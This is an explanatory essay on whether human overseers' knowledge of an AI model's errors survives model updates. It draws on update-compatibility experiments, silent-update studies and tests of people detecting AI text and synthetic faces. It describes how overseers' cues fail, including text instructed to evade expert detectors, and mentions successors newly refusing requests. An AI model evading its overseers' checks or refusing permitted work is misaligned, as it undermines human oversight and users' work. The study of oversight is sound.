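# Whether Overseers' Expertise With One AI Model Carries Over to Its Successor

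## What an overseer learns about a model and what an update changes

Human oversight of an AI model means reviewing its outputs and deciding which to accept, which to check and which to stop. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that many fields now regard it as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. An overseer gets to know the model over time. When the developer retrains or replaces it, the overseer has to review the successor with habits formed on the old model.

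Radiologists at University Hospitals Cleveland Medical Center have been through such a change. They use an AI tool that runs in the background on lung-screening scans and scores the calcium in the heart's arteries, a marker of heart disease. Carey, in *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery*, reports that the vendor replaced version 1.3 with version 1.4 across the whole system and advertised better diagnostic performance. The hospital's researchers ran both versions on scans of 110 patients. Ten of the patients had coronary stents, small metal tubes that hold an artery open. Version 1.3 had found none of these and version 1.4 found eight. But in patients without stents the mean calcium score fell from 452.7 to 288.5, and 18 patients dropped from the moderate risk category to the minimal one. The radiologists mostly preferred the old version, and they could not simply switch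 back to it. (Their preference is the only evidence Carey gives as to which version was nearer the truth. The scores alone show only that the two disagree.)

Suppose one of these radiologists had learned, over months with version 1.3, to trust its calcium scores and to look for stents herself. Under version 1.4, her search for stents is mostly wasted, and her trust in the scores may be dangerous. She can still read an artery on a scan as well as before. The Cleveland team compared two pieces of software and did not measure the radiologists' own accuracy, so we don't know whether anything like this happened there. The general question is whether what an overseer learned from one model still helps with the next, or leads the overseer to trust the next one in the wrong places.

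### Three kinds of expertise

The radiologist's experience has parts that an update could treat quite differently.

An overseer learns, among other things, where the model errs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls the line between a model's successes and its failures the error boundary. It writes this boundary as a function f that takes an input x and the model's output h(x) and returns true if the output is right and false if it is wrong. The overseer's mental model, m(x′), is a rougher version of f, where x′ stands for the features the overseer can see. A doctor may know that a patient skips medication when the records do not show it, while the software may use laboratory trends that the doctor has not looked at. Where f and m disagree, the overseer either accepts a wrong output or overrides a right one.

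People seem to learn an error boundary piecemeal. Bansal and colleagues had crowd workers play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. A worker could accept Marvin's verdict, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, or press a button that gave the correct answer for no pay. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only when Marvin had a better than 80% chance of being right. In one game, Marvin failed on every small circle. The worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, then made another mistake on a red one before learning the full rule. Most of the worker's mistakes came in the first 45 rounds. The game required no skill at spotting defects, so it isolates knowledge of the error boundary but bears little resemblance to professional work.

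Overseers also learn what the model's errors look like. They learn to use cues, which are visible features of an output that they read as signs of error, such as a hedge, an odd turn of phrase, or a citation with no page number. Gaube and colleagues identify three conditions for using a cue: it has to be available, the overseer has to notice it, and the overseer has to interpret it correctly. If a successor no longer hedges when it is wrong, the cue is no longer available. If it hedges just as often when it is right as when it is wrong, the overseer may misinterpret the cue. This second change is probably harder to detect, because the overseer still sees the familiar sign and reads it the same way.

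The remaining part is skill in checking work in the field, whatever produced it. An accountant can redo a sum and a programmer can run the tests without knowing anything about the model. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found a similar division when they asked 26 people to think aloud while predicting incomes and classifying biographies with an AI's help. Participants overrode the AI because they had a strong answer of their own, because its explanation relied on features they thought irrelevant, or because they believed the case was beyond what the AI could do. Only the last reason depends on knowing the AI. The study shows that people use these different reasons, but it is weak evidence of how much professional overseers rely on each, because most of the participants had used machine learning often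 or called themselves experts in it.

Skill in checking probably survives an update best, at least until a successor produces work that the overseer can no longer check. But the three are not independent in practice. Overseers don't have time to check everything, so they rely on their knowledge of the error boundary to decide what to check. If their mental model is outdated, even excellent checkers will check the wrong cases.

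### Kinds of update

In the mildest kind of update, the developer keeps the task and much of the design and retrains the model on more data. The Cleveland update, which added training data and some model parameters, was roughly of this kind. Average accuracy usually rises, but the average can hide negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the successor gets wrong.

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of examples, often to change its tone or which requests it refuses. This could change the model's manner considerably while leaving most of its errors in place. In that case, an overseer's cues would go out of date before their mental model did.

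A new version of a model may have little in common with its predecessor except the name. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products*, a study of software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis, found that new versions of two products outperformed the old ones. It also warned that updates arrive rapidly, can involve large changes in the underlying neural network, and reach users all over the world. An update can also change what the software is used for. *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence* describes a general hospital that used version 2 of a chest X-ray tool, which marked three types of lesion, for about a year before switching in March 2021 to version 3, which marked nine. The same users therefore had a year's experience of the software on three types of lesion but none on the other six.

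In all these cases somebody at least announced a new version. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) study changes that materially affect a system's behaviour without public disclosure. A provider may change the model itself, for instance by storing its weights at lower numerical precision to save computing cost. It may also change the standing instructions it gives the model, the safety filters, the documents the model can retrieve, or the routing that decides which model answers a request. Of the nine providers they examined, two published a table showing which dated version each general model name currently points to. None of the seven that also run a chatbot disclosed which dated version was behind it. The name deepseek-chat covered ten successive releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek documented those releases, but an overseer working inside another company's product would have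 seen the same name throughout.

Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure, so their figures don't show how often a model's behaviour changes while its name stays the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists three possible effects of such changes: lower accuracy on a task, refusals of requests that the model used to handle, and output in a format that other software cannot read. Overseers who know about an update have a reason to doubt their old mental model, which a silent update does not give them.

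### Measuring an overseer's accuracy

Any claim about whether expertise survived an update needs a measure of the overseer's performance. Each output is right or wrong, and the overseer either passes it or flags it. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer flags, and the wrong outputs that the overseer passes are misses. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of right outputs that the overseer flags.

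Neither the hit rate (H) nor the false-alarm rate (F) means much alone, since an overseer who flags everything catches every error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, therefore propose using signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well a person tells errors from correct outputs) from response bias (how readily the person reports an error). The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, an update might make an overseer warier, raising the hit rate from 80% to 90% and the false-alarm rate from 20% to 34%. Because d′ is about 1.7 both times, the overseer is flagging more outputs but is no better at telling errors from correct ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) draws a related distinction between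 the payoff people lose by following the AI too often or too seldom and the payoff they lose by failing to tell its good advice from its bad.

An overseer is calibrated if about 90% of the outputs they feel 90% sure of are right. After an update, the overseer's old confidence levels may be too high for some kinds of cases and too low for others, even if they are about right overall.

Employers tend to care most about the joint score, the accuracy of human and AI together, but it is an unreliable guide to expertise because it can rise while the human gets hardly any better at catching errors. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini on questions of knowledge, reading and deception detection. Choosing between the human and the AI answer according to their confidence gave 69.3% correct, against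 68.9% for the AI alone. There was little to gain, because the AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of items. On the questions where the AI was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. But the improvement came where the AI's suggestion was correct. Where it was wrong, their gain of 5.3 points was not statistically significant.

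All these measures need a standard of truth that is independent of the overseer. *AI in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026), a study of two versions of a fracture-detection tool, used the radiographers' reports as its reference. This is a reasonable way to compare software, but it cannot show whether the radiographers missed more fractures with one version than with the other, because it treats their reports as correct.

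### Transfer and how to test for it

Psychologists call the effect of earlier learning on a later task "transfer", and Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth offered an influential theory of it in 1901. Transfer is positive if overseers who know the old model do better on the successor than equally skilled people who never used the old one, zero if the two groups do equally well, and negative if the experienced group does worse. In *Interface changes causing accidents. An empirical study of negative transfer*, Besnard explains that experts reuse familiar actions on a new device to save mental effort, and that these actions can cause accidents when the device has changed. Transfer can also be positive on one measure and negative on another. For example, a sailor on a new ship may reach for the alarm switch faster than a novice would but press the wrong one.

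An overseer may do much worse with the successor than with the old model and still outperform every newcomer, so a drop in performance is not enough to show negative transfer.

A proper test therefore has experienced overseers and newcomers of equal skill in the field check the same outputs from the same successor. Ideally, the experimenter randomly assigns who trains on the old model, since long-serving staff differ from new staff in many other ways. The test also needs a record of the experienced group's accuracy on the old model. Without it, a tie on the successor could mean that the update wiped out the experienced group's advantage or that the group never had one. Suppose experienced overseers caught 70% of the old model's errors and newcomers caught 50%, and on the successor the rates are 55% and 45%. Transfer is positive, because the experienced group still leads by ten points, half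 its original advantage. Its rate fell by fifteen points, but newcomers also did five points worse on the successor than newcomers had done on the old model, so the successor's errors were probably harder for anyone to catch.

Negative flips are worth scoring separately, since experience may help on unchanged cases but hurt on the flips. It is also useful to keep one group on the old model, which separates the effect of an update from the effect of more practice. Showing transfer still requires a comparison with newcomers to the successor. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes an experiment in which players learned one model's error boundary and then received a more accurate model. The error boundary stayed the same for some players, introduced no new errors for others, and introduced new errors for the rest. The experiment also tracked how players did without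 an update. Tests that include professional overseers, current models and all of these comparisons appear to be scarce.

Organisations can usually get only a before-and-after comparison of the same staff, which misleads most when the successor is better. Suppose the old model errs on 200 of 1,000 outputs and the overseer catches 140 of these errors, so 60 get through. The successor errs on 50 of 1,000 and the overseer catches 25, so 25 get through. The overseer's hit rate has fallen from 70% to 50%, which looks like lost expertise, but the number of errors getting through has also fallen by more than half, which looks like success. Neither figure shows whether knowing the old model helped, because nobody knows how many of the successor's 50 errors a newcomer would have caught.

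There is also good reason to expect the hit rate to fall even if the overseer's knowledge stays sound, because people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When one cell in ten was cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and they missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. The experiment involved no AI. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies the same effect to AI output and argues that checking a highly accurate system can cost more because its few remaining errors are easy to miss.

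Harder work distorts the comparison in the same direction. After March 2021, users of the chest X-ray tool who went from three types of lesion to nine could have missed more of its errors because they had six new types to judge. People also tend to give a stronger model harder jobs, so a successor's errors may be harder to see even if its error rate is the same.

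## The case that an update breaks the overseer's expertise

A successor can make fewer errors than the old model and still leave its overseer worse off. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, argue this with the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will be readmitted to hospital. She uses the predictions to decide whom to enrol in a costly support programme that may prevent readmission. The software is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. Then the developer releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes new errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and goes on trusting its predictions for them.

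Suppose, for example, that the doctor sees 1,000 patients. The old version makes 50 errors, all on younger patients, whose cases she works out for herself. If her own judgement is sound, none of these errors affects a patient. The new version makes only 20 errors, all on elderly patients, and she accepts all 20. The software now makes 60% fewer errors, but the number that affect patients has risen from none to 20. She also still spends time working out the younger patients' cases, even though the software no longer makes errors on them.

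Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), a summary for general readers, points out that developers usually decide whether to release an update by its accuracy on benchmark data. By that standard, the new version is better. Bansal (2021), in *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, compares relying on this standard to the mistake of picking a tennis doubles partner by singles ranking.

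In the full paper, the doctor "takes the wrong actions for some elderly patients", but in the shorter workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, she "might take" them. The more cautious wording is better because the doctor still has her medical judgement and may reject a bad recommendation even from software she trusts.

### Why old knowledge can do harm

The example depends on where the new errors fall, and the researchers give an exact condition for this. Let m(x) be true when the overseer trusts the AI on input x. Let h₁ be the old model and h₂ the successor, and let A(x, u) be true when u is the right action for x. An update is locally compatible with the overseer's mental model if, for every x,

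[m(x) and A(x, h₁(x))] implies A(x, h₂(x)).

The condition requires the successor to be right wherever the overseer trusts the AI and the old model was right. A new error on a case the overseer checks anyway doesn't violate it. The same update can therefore be harmless for one doctor and dangerous for a colleague who has learned to trust the software on different patients. A developer with thousands of users can't track what each one trusts, so the researchers also define a stricter condition, global compatibility, under which the successor must be right wherever the old model was. The compatibility score measures how close an update comes to meeting this stricter condition.

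The doctor stopped checking elderly patients because a year of evidence showed that checking them was a waste of time. This makes the argument stronger than the familiar complaint that people trust machines too much. A colleague who had never worked out where the software was reliable might still be checking these patients and would catch some of the new errors. The doctor is unlikely to discover the errors except through their consequences, because she no longer checks.

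Knowledge can get in the way like this in chess. *Inflexibility of experts--reality or myth?* (2008) reports experiments in which players tried to solve problems that had a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. The familiar solution kept even experts from finding the better one. The parallel is loose, because the players were not supervising anything and no machine had changed, but the experiments do show that experts can be misled by what they already know.

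There is also some evidence that users keep trusting an AI after an update has made it worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier research in which users often did this.

Hatherley (2025) makes this argument about medicine in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*. He uses the term "update opacity" to mean that even experts who inspect a model cannot say why its output for a given input differs from the previous version's. Suppose a doctor sees two patients with the same symptoms and history, one before an update and one after it, and the software gives them different diagnoses. The later diagnosis is not necessarily right, and the doctor cannot tell whether the change was an improvement. She may defer to it anyway, out of exhaustion or because she assumes that the latest version must be the best. Hatherley thinks the problem is worst for users who know the old version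 well and are confident in it.

Hatherley argues that the usual explanation tools can't show an overseer what an update has changed, because they describe only the current version. Bansal's experiments give another reason to doubt that the software's explanations would warn her. People judged reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was right.

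Hatherley also considers the objection that this is a double standard, since colleagues change their minds without telling anyone and medical guidelines change for reasons that many doctors never learn. He answers that opaque changes cause trouble there too, citing the confusion among hospital staff when the rules on protective equipment kept changing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But a doctor can ask a colleague why their advice has changed. An AI system can also change dramatically after a small update, and can affect far more decisions at once. The point about asking is weaker for chatbots, which will give reasons on request, though a successor's account of its own answer is poor evidence of why the old model answered differently.

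### The box-sorting experiment

The argument would be difficult to test on doctors. They differ in medical skill, which would be hard to separate from their knowledge of the software, and a researcher can't choose where a hospital's software makes mistakes. So the researchers tested the argument with Marvin's assembly-line game.

The online workers who played it earned about $20 an hour on average. In each round they saw a box-like object with visible features such as colour, shape and size. The payoffs were again $0.04 for accepting a right verdict, −$0.16 for accepting a wrong one and 0 for pressing the button, which stood for the time and effort of doing the work oneself. The researchers told players the payoffs and Marvin's accuracy, which was 80% at the start, but players had to work out the error boundary from each round's result.

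Under these payoffs, players can expect to make money only by learning the error boundary. A player who always accepts expects to earn 0.80 × $0.04 − 0.20 × $0.16 = 0, and a player who never accepts also earns 0. Learning to recognise defective boxes doesn't help, because the researchers assigned the true answers at random.

Before turning to updates, the researchers checked whether players with better mental models scored higher. Players reported when they thought Marvin was wrong, and the researchers sorted these reports into correct, partly correct, unsure and wrong without looking at the scores. Players with a correct mental model scored highest, followed by those with a partly correct one, then those who were unsure or wrong. This was expected, since the game rewarded only knowing when Marvin was wrong, but it confirms that the players had learned something an update could invalidate.

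The update experiment lasted 150 rounds. At round 75 Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, and the researchers divided the players into three groups:

- For one group the error boundary stayed the same. (Accuracy can still rise in this case if Marvin errs on fewer of the objects inside the boundary, or if such objects turn up less often.)
- Another group got a compatible boundary, with no new errors. If Marvin had erred on blue squares, for instance, he might now err only on small blue squares.
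- The remaining group got an incompatible boundary, which also depended on three features but included objects that Marvin used to get right.

Players with the incompatible update scored lower than the researchers' estimate for players with no update, even though their Marvin had become more accurate. Players with the compatible update scored higher than that estimate. In the published curves, scores rise as players learn the original boundary, then level off. The update disrupts the scores, which level off again once players have adjusted.

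The comparison between the compatible and incompatible groups is the most informative. In both groups, Marvin was right 85% of the time and its errors depended on three features, so neither accuracy nor the number of features to learn can explain the gap between them. Only the incompatible group faced new errors.

The game probably understates the problem in one respect, because players learned the result of each decision immediately and could start correcting their mental models within a round or two of the first new error. The doctor has to wait weeks to see whether a patient comes back. If the software wrongly predicts a readmission and she enrols the patient, who then stays well, she can't tell whether the prediction was wrong or the programme worked.

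Marvin's errors were also much more predictable than those of most real models. In the companion study, Bansal and colleagues tested a version in which Marvin erred on 85% of the objects inside the boundary and 15% of those outside it. Players hardly learned this boundary, and the share who made the best choice stayed close to half. When errors fell only inside the boundary, players improved with practice, even when Marvin sometimes judged objects inside it correctly.

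If a successor's errors are scattered, relearning them could take far longer than it did in the game. But if the old model's errors were scattered too, its overseers may never have had much of a mental model to lose. The argument is therefore strongest when the old model failed in a regular way that people could learn.

### How much an outdated mental model can cost

The payoffs in the game allow a rough calculation of how bad an update could be. In a hypothetical extreme case, which is not a result of the experiment, a trained worker knows Marvin's original error boundary perfectly. She accepts the 80% of verdicts that are right and does the other 20% of the work herself. After the update, Marvin errs on 15% of cases, all of them cases where she accepts his verdict.

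| Worker | Accepts, Marvin right | Accepts, Marvin wrong | Does it herself | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained worker before the update | 80% | 0% | 20% | $0.032 |
| Same worker after it, with her old mental model | 65% | 15% | 20% | $0.002 |
| Newcomer who accepts everything after the update | 85% | 15% | 0% | $0.010 |
| Worker who has relearned the boundary | 85% | 0% | 15% | $0.034 |

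The trained worker now earns almost nothing, although Marvin has improved. On the cases where she trusts Marvin, it is now right 65 times out of 80, or 81% of the time, and she makes money by accepting its verdicts only if it is right more than 80% of the time. She also earns less than a newcomer who knows nothing and accepts every verdict, which is negative transfer.

She does not fall behind the newcomer because she misses more errors, since both of them accept all of Marvin's wrong verdicts. The gap of $0.008 comes entirely from the 20% of cases that she still does herself, now that Marvin gets them all right. A comparison with a newcomer who does the same amount of checking is more telling. If this newcomer checked one case in five at random, she would catch a fifth of the errors and earn $0.008 a round. The trained worker puts in the same effort and catches none. (She does still earn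 slightly more than an extremely cautious newcomer, who would do every case herself and earn nothing.)

The worker loses less if only some of the errors are new. Let n be the share of all cases that are new errors where she trusts Marvin. Each one turns a gain of 4 cents into a loss of 16, so she earns $0.032 − $0.20n per round. For her to earn less than the newcomer who accepts everything, n must be above 0.11, which means that almost three quarters of Marvin's remaining errors must fall where she trusts him. But any new error there leaves her earning less than before the update.

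The possible gain from the update is also much smaller than the possible loss. If none of the errors is new, she goes on earning $0.032 per round, and once she has learned exactly where Marvin has improved, she earns $0.034. She can therefore gain at most a fifth of a cent per round but lose as much as three cents. Much of this imbalance comes from the payoffs, since a wrong acceptance costs four times what a right one earns, and an overseer with smaller penalties for mistakes would risk less.

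Whether the update pays off also depends on how long she takes to relearn the boundary. Compared with having no update, each round with her outdated mental model costs her $0.030, and each round after she has relearned the boundary gains her $0.002, so she needs fifteen good rounds to make up for one bad one. Suppose, for simplicity, that she relearns the whole boundary at once. With 75 rounds left in the game, the update pays off only if she does so within four rounds. If she kept the same successor for 10,000 rounds, she could take about 600 rounds and still come out ahead.

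So the experiment, which stopped 75 rounds after the update, was likely to make an incompatible update look bad. A hospital that keeps a successor for years might reasonably accept a few bad weeks if the errors weren't catastrophic. But if the trained worker needed 45 rounds to relearn each new boundary, about as many as the player whose Marvin failed on small circles needed, she would need at least 720 rounds between updates to break even. With more frequent updates of this kind, she would be better off if Marvin had never improved.

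### How far the experiment supports the argument

The experiment shows that an incompatible update can lower people's scores, but neither the workshop paper nor the chapter in Bansal's dissertation gives the size of the drop or a statistical test. The researchers published the result as a set of curves. Hatherley cites the study as showing "precipitous drops" in performance, followed by a return to the earlier level. The curves do have that shape, but "precipitous" is a strong word for a drop without a published size.

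The line for players without an update is also uncertain. The workshop paper presents it as the performance of workers who had no update, but in the dissertation Bansal explains that it comes from the earlier experiments and that the researchers extended it by assuming players had stopped improving by round 75. If players would have kept improving, the true line would be higher, so the incompatible update would look even worse and the benefit of the compatible update would shrink or disappear. If players would have become tired or careless, the true line would be lower and the harm from the incompatible update would be smaller. The difference between the compatible and incompatible groups deserves the most weight partly because it doesn't depend on this line.

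In the experiments on mental models, the researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who were clicking at random. This left about 19 of the 25 workers hired for each condition. The account of the update experiment does not repeat this rule or give the size of the groups. If the rule applied there, it could have exaggerated the average harm by removing people who never learned the boundary, leaving those with the most to lose from an update. It could also have hidden some of the harm by removing people whose total scores were low because the update hurt them most.

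A single small study deserves little weight in any case. In *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins worries that many experiments in this field cost too much for other researchers to repeat. Cost is hardly an obstacle here, because the study's researchers released the game as open-source software and anyone can hire online workers to play it.

A more important gap is that the experiment had no newcomers, so the fall in scores cannot show negative transfer. The calculation above proves that negative transfer is possible under the game's payoffs, but it assumes that every new error falls in the worst place and that the worker doesn't adjust, whereas real players did. It would have been easy to settle the question by adding a group of newcomers who started with the updated Marvin at round 75.

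Because the true answers were random, players also could not look at a box and suspect that Marvin was wrong about it. Their only expertise was their knowledge of Marvin's error boundary, so an update that moved the boundary could make all of it obsolete. By contrast, a doctor may well object when software recommends no support after discharge for a frail patient living alone, whatever her experience with the software. In 2021 Bansal was still calling for real-world studies that combine people's own problem-solving with their learned trust in an AI, and *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) has since examined model updates in a real task, identifying people in historical photographs.

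The researchers concede that people may not need a mental model if they can quickly check whether a recommendation is right, or if they become so skilled that the AI has nothing left to contribute. These exceptions cover a good deal of ordinary work. A programmer who can run a reliable set of tests in a minute, for example, has little need to remember which kinds of code the old model got wrong. The doctor has no such test, because she has to decide before anyone knows whether the patient will be back.

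## The case that expertise carries over

Players of the Marvin game had only one thing to learn, and the researchers could change it at will. Real overseers also know how a model writes and how to do the work it helps with. If a successor is similar enough to the old model, most of this knowledge should still be useful, and an experienced overseer should start out much better at the job than a newcomer.

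The theory behind this view comes from Thorndike and Woodworth's *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901). They held that practice at one task improves another only as far as the two share "identical elements", such as a letter to look for or a page layout. They doubted that people have general powers of attention and accuracy, which schools at the time claimed to train. On their theory, every habit an overseer forms in a year of watching one model remains useful if it still fits the successor, though the overseer doesn't become more vigilant in general.

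One of their experiments resembles looking for errors. Five people practised marking every word containing both e and s on a page. Before and after the practice, they also marked words containing other pairs of letters. On pages of the same style, the participants' accuracy improved most for s with p and e with r, which each share a letter with the practised pair. They marked a 19% larger share of the target words for one pair and a 13% larger share for the other.

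Speed carried over better than accuracy, which is worrying for oversight. After one person practised marking English verbs for about 250 minutes, their errors on verbs fell from 22 to 11. When they marked other parts of speech, they worked slightly faster than before the practice, but their errors rose from 15 to 50. Each figure comes from a single record, and the pages varied in difficulty. Eight people who had no practice also got faster and missed more words on a second test, so repetition alone may explain part of the pattern.

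### What successive models share

In theory, how well expertise carries over depends on how much a successor has in common with the old model. Successors do seem to share a good deal of their predecessors' style. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs and asked other AI models who wrote them. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including texts by two models released after it. It could hardly have learned those two models' style directly, so it must have recognised something they shared with earlier models from the same labs.

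Opus 5.5 almost never identified a recent model by its exact name, and usually named an older one from the same lab. An AI is unlikely to know the name of a model released after its training, so this doesn't show that the versions are indistinguishable. The judges were AI models, which may notice things people miss, but a person could learn to see many of the features they cited. For example, GPT models hedge their claims and leave out the serial comma, and Gemini models use a lot of intensifiers and clichés.

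A lab's style can also change abruptly. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by Kimi K2.6 to the Chinese lab Moonshot. But Fable 5.2 and two other AI judges attributed at least 89% of the texts by the next release, Kimi K3, to Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs, which would explain the change. An overseer who moved from K2.6 to K3 might therefore benefit less from experience than one who had been using Claude.

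### Experienced users and models that were new to them

Evidence that people's own knowledge carries over comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They hired nine people to read English non-fiction articles and decide whether a human or an AI had written each one. Five of the nine, whom the researchers call experts, often used AI models for writing tasks such as editing and copywriting. The other four used them rarely, never, or only for other purposes. The experts read 300 articles in five batches of 60. Half of each batch was by human journalists and half was by an AI working from the same titles. The nonexperts read only one batch. (The paper's introduction counts 1,790 annotations and its methods section 1,740, which is what these numbers add up to.)

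On that batch, the nonexperts flagged 56.7% of GPT-4o's articles and about 52% of the human ones, little better than chance. The experts flagged 92.7% and 3.3%, respectively. Nobody had trained the experts or told them which articles they had got wrong.

The remaining batches tested whether this skill extended to other models. Four of the five experts had not used Claude before. OpenAI released o1 during the experiments, and none of the experts had encountered a model with such advanced reasoning. For the "humanised" batch, the researchers paid the experts to list the clues they looked for, then instructed o1-pro to avoid those clues. The table gives the percentage of AI-written articles that each expert flagged, with the percentage of human articles they wrongly flagged in brackets.

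| Articles by | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.7 (3.3) | 96.7 (0) | 86.7 (6.7) | 90.0 (6.7) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 (0) | 80.0 (30) | 100 (0) | 96.7 (13.3) | 93.3 (6.7) | 100 (0) |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100 (0) | 86.7 (10) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (10) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (0) |
| o1-pro | 96.7 (6.7) | 90.0 (10) | 16.7 (0) | 100 (0) | 93.3 (0) | 96.7 (0) |
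| o1-pro, humanised | 90.0 (23.3) | 86.7 (10) | 0 (3.3) | 100 (0) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (0) |

The study's best-known result is that the majority vote was wrong about one article in 300. But a vote of five can still be right when one member fails completely, as happened here. The experts' average hit rate fell from 92.7% on GPT-4o to 79.3% on o1-pro and 74.0% on the humanised articles. Without Expert 3, the averages are 94.2%, 95.0% and 92.5%, so the drop came from Expert 3's collapse, and the other four experts' skill carried over almost intact. An organisation with a single overseer for each case would have no majority vote to correct such a failure.

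Expert 3 failed because the o1-pro articles used contractions and slang, which this expert took as signs of a human writer. Expert 3 had never mentioned formality when judging Claude's articles or the paraphrased ones, but mentioned it in 66.7% of explanations for the o1-pro batch and 83.3% for the humanised one. Expert 2's trouble with Claude fits the theory of identical elements well. This expert relied more than the others on a list of words that AI overuses, and did not know which words Claude overuses. Expert 2's hit rate fell while the false-alarm rate rose from 0 to 30%, so this expert had become worse at telling human articles from AI ones, not just more or less suspicious.

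The experts who did well seem to have had more than one cue to fall back on. Of all their explanations, 53.1% mentioned vocabulary, such as "testament" and "crucial", 35.9% predictable sentence patterns, such as lists of exactly three items, 24.8% grammar and punctuation, 23.7% a lack of originality and 22.3% quotations. The mix changed with the models. Vocabulary featured in 69.8% of correct explanations about GPT-4o's articles but only 42.3% of those about the humanised ones. Most of the GPT-4o and Claude articles included someone called Emily or Sarah, while o1-pro's tended to use the names of real people. The experts also noticed that titles such as "Dr." appeared much more often in the humanised articles than in journalists' writing. Their average confidence slipped from 4.39 to 4.21 out of 5 on o1-pro, so they had some sense that the task had become harder.

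A proper test of transfer needs newcomers judging o1-pro, and the study has none. But the nonexperts barely beat chance on GPT-4o, and it's hard to believe they would have done much better on o1-pro, so transfer was almost certainly positive for four of the five experts.

It is less clear what carried over. People who edit and write copy may read prose more closely than others do, in which case the study is evidence that skill in editing and writing lasts, not that knowledge about models does. The same doubt applies to *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios* (2020), in which people with much experience of AI were roughly 15% better at telling real faces from generated ones. Neither study assigned experience at random.

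Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with experienced users and the models of 2026, and there are some reasons to expect weaker results. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people detected GPT-3's text less well than GPT-2's. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used AI models as the judges and found that newer models' text was generally harder to detect. The 15 judges averaged 80% accuracy on text by Llama 3.3, an older model, and 72.8% on text by Claude Opus 4.7. However, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 99.2% across text by all the models, old and new. The newer models' text therefore still had signs of AI writing, though people may no longer be able to see them.

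### Faces from older and newer generators

Research on synthetic faces could provide a cleaner test, because a researcher can train people on one image generator and test them on the next. No published study seems to have done so. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, come closest. They first had annotators catalogue the visible flaws in 100 faces from each of five generators. The annotators found 13 kinds of flaw in faces from StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020, such as mismatched earrings and hair that merges with the skin. All 13 also occurred in faces from its successor, StyleGAN3, and each was at least roughly as common there. Only two of the 13 occurred in faces from GPT-5. (A different annotator labelled each generator's faces, so some of the difference may lie in the annotators, although a researcher reviewed all the labels.)

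If these counts are about right, someone who had learned StyleGAN2's flaws would have been well prepared for StyleGAN3 but poorly prepared for GPT-5. How much a model shares with the next one evidently varies widely.

The researchers then randomly assigned each of 524 people to one generator and tested them before and after a short training session. Some learned only the flaws of their own generator, while others had general training that covered all five. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when people judged one image at a time.

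| Generator | General training, before → after | Specific training, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5 → 67.6 | 58.0 → 68.4 |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3 → 72.0 | 65.1 → 79.2 |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72.8 → 77.3 | 70.0 → 83.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88.0 → 81.2 | 89.4 → 97.4 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75.1 → 75.7 | 82.0 → 93.9 |

General training made people worse on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and hardly helped on GPT-5. In both cases they became more likely to reject real photographs. The general course included the right cues for these generators but mixed them with cues for others. This counts against the view that expertise carries over, because an overseer who has learned an old model's flaws is in a similar position. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* reports a related problem from an experiment that trained some of its 184 participants. The trained group's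 average accuracy rose by only 3.69 percentage points, and the training seemed to make people worse at recognising real faces.

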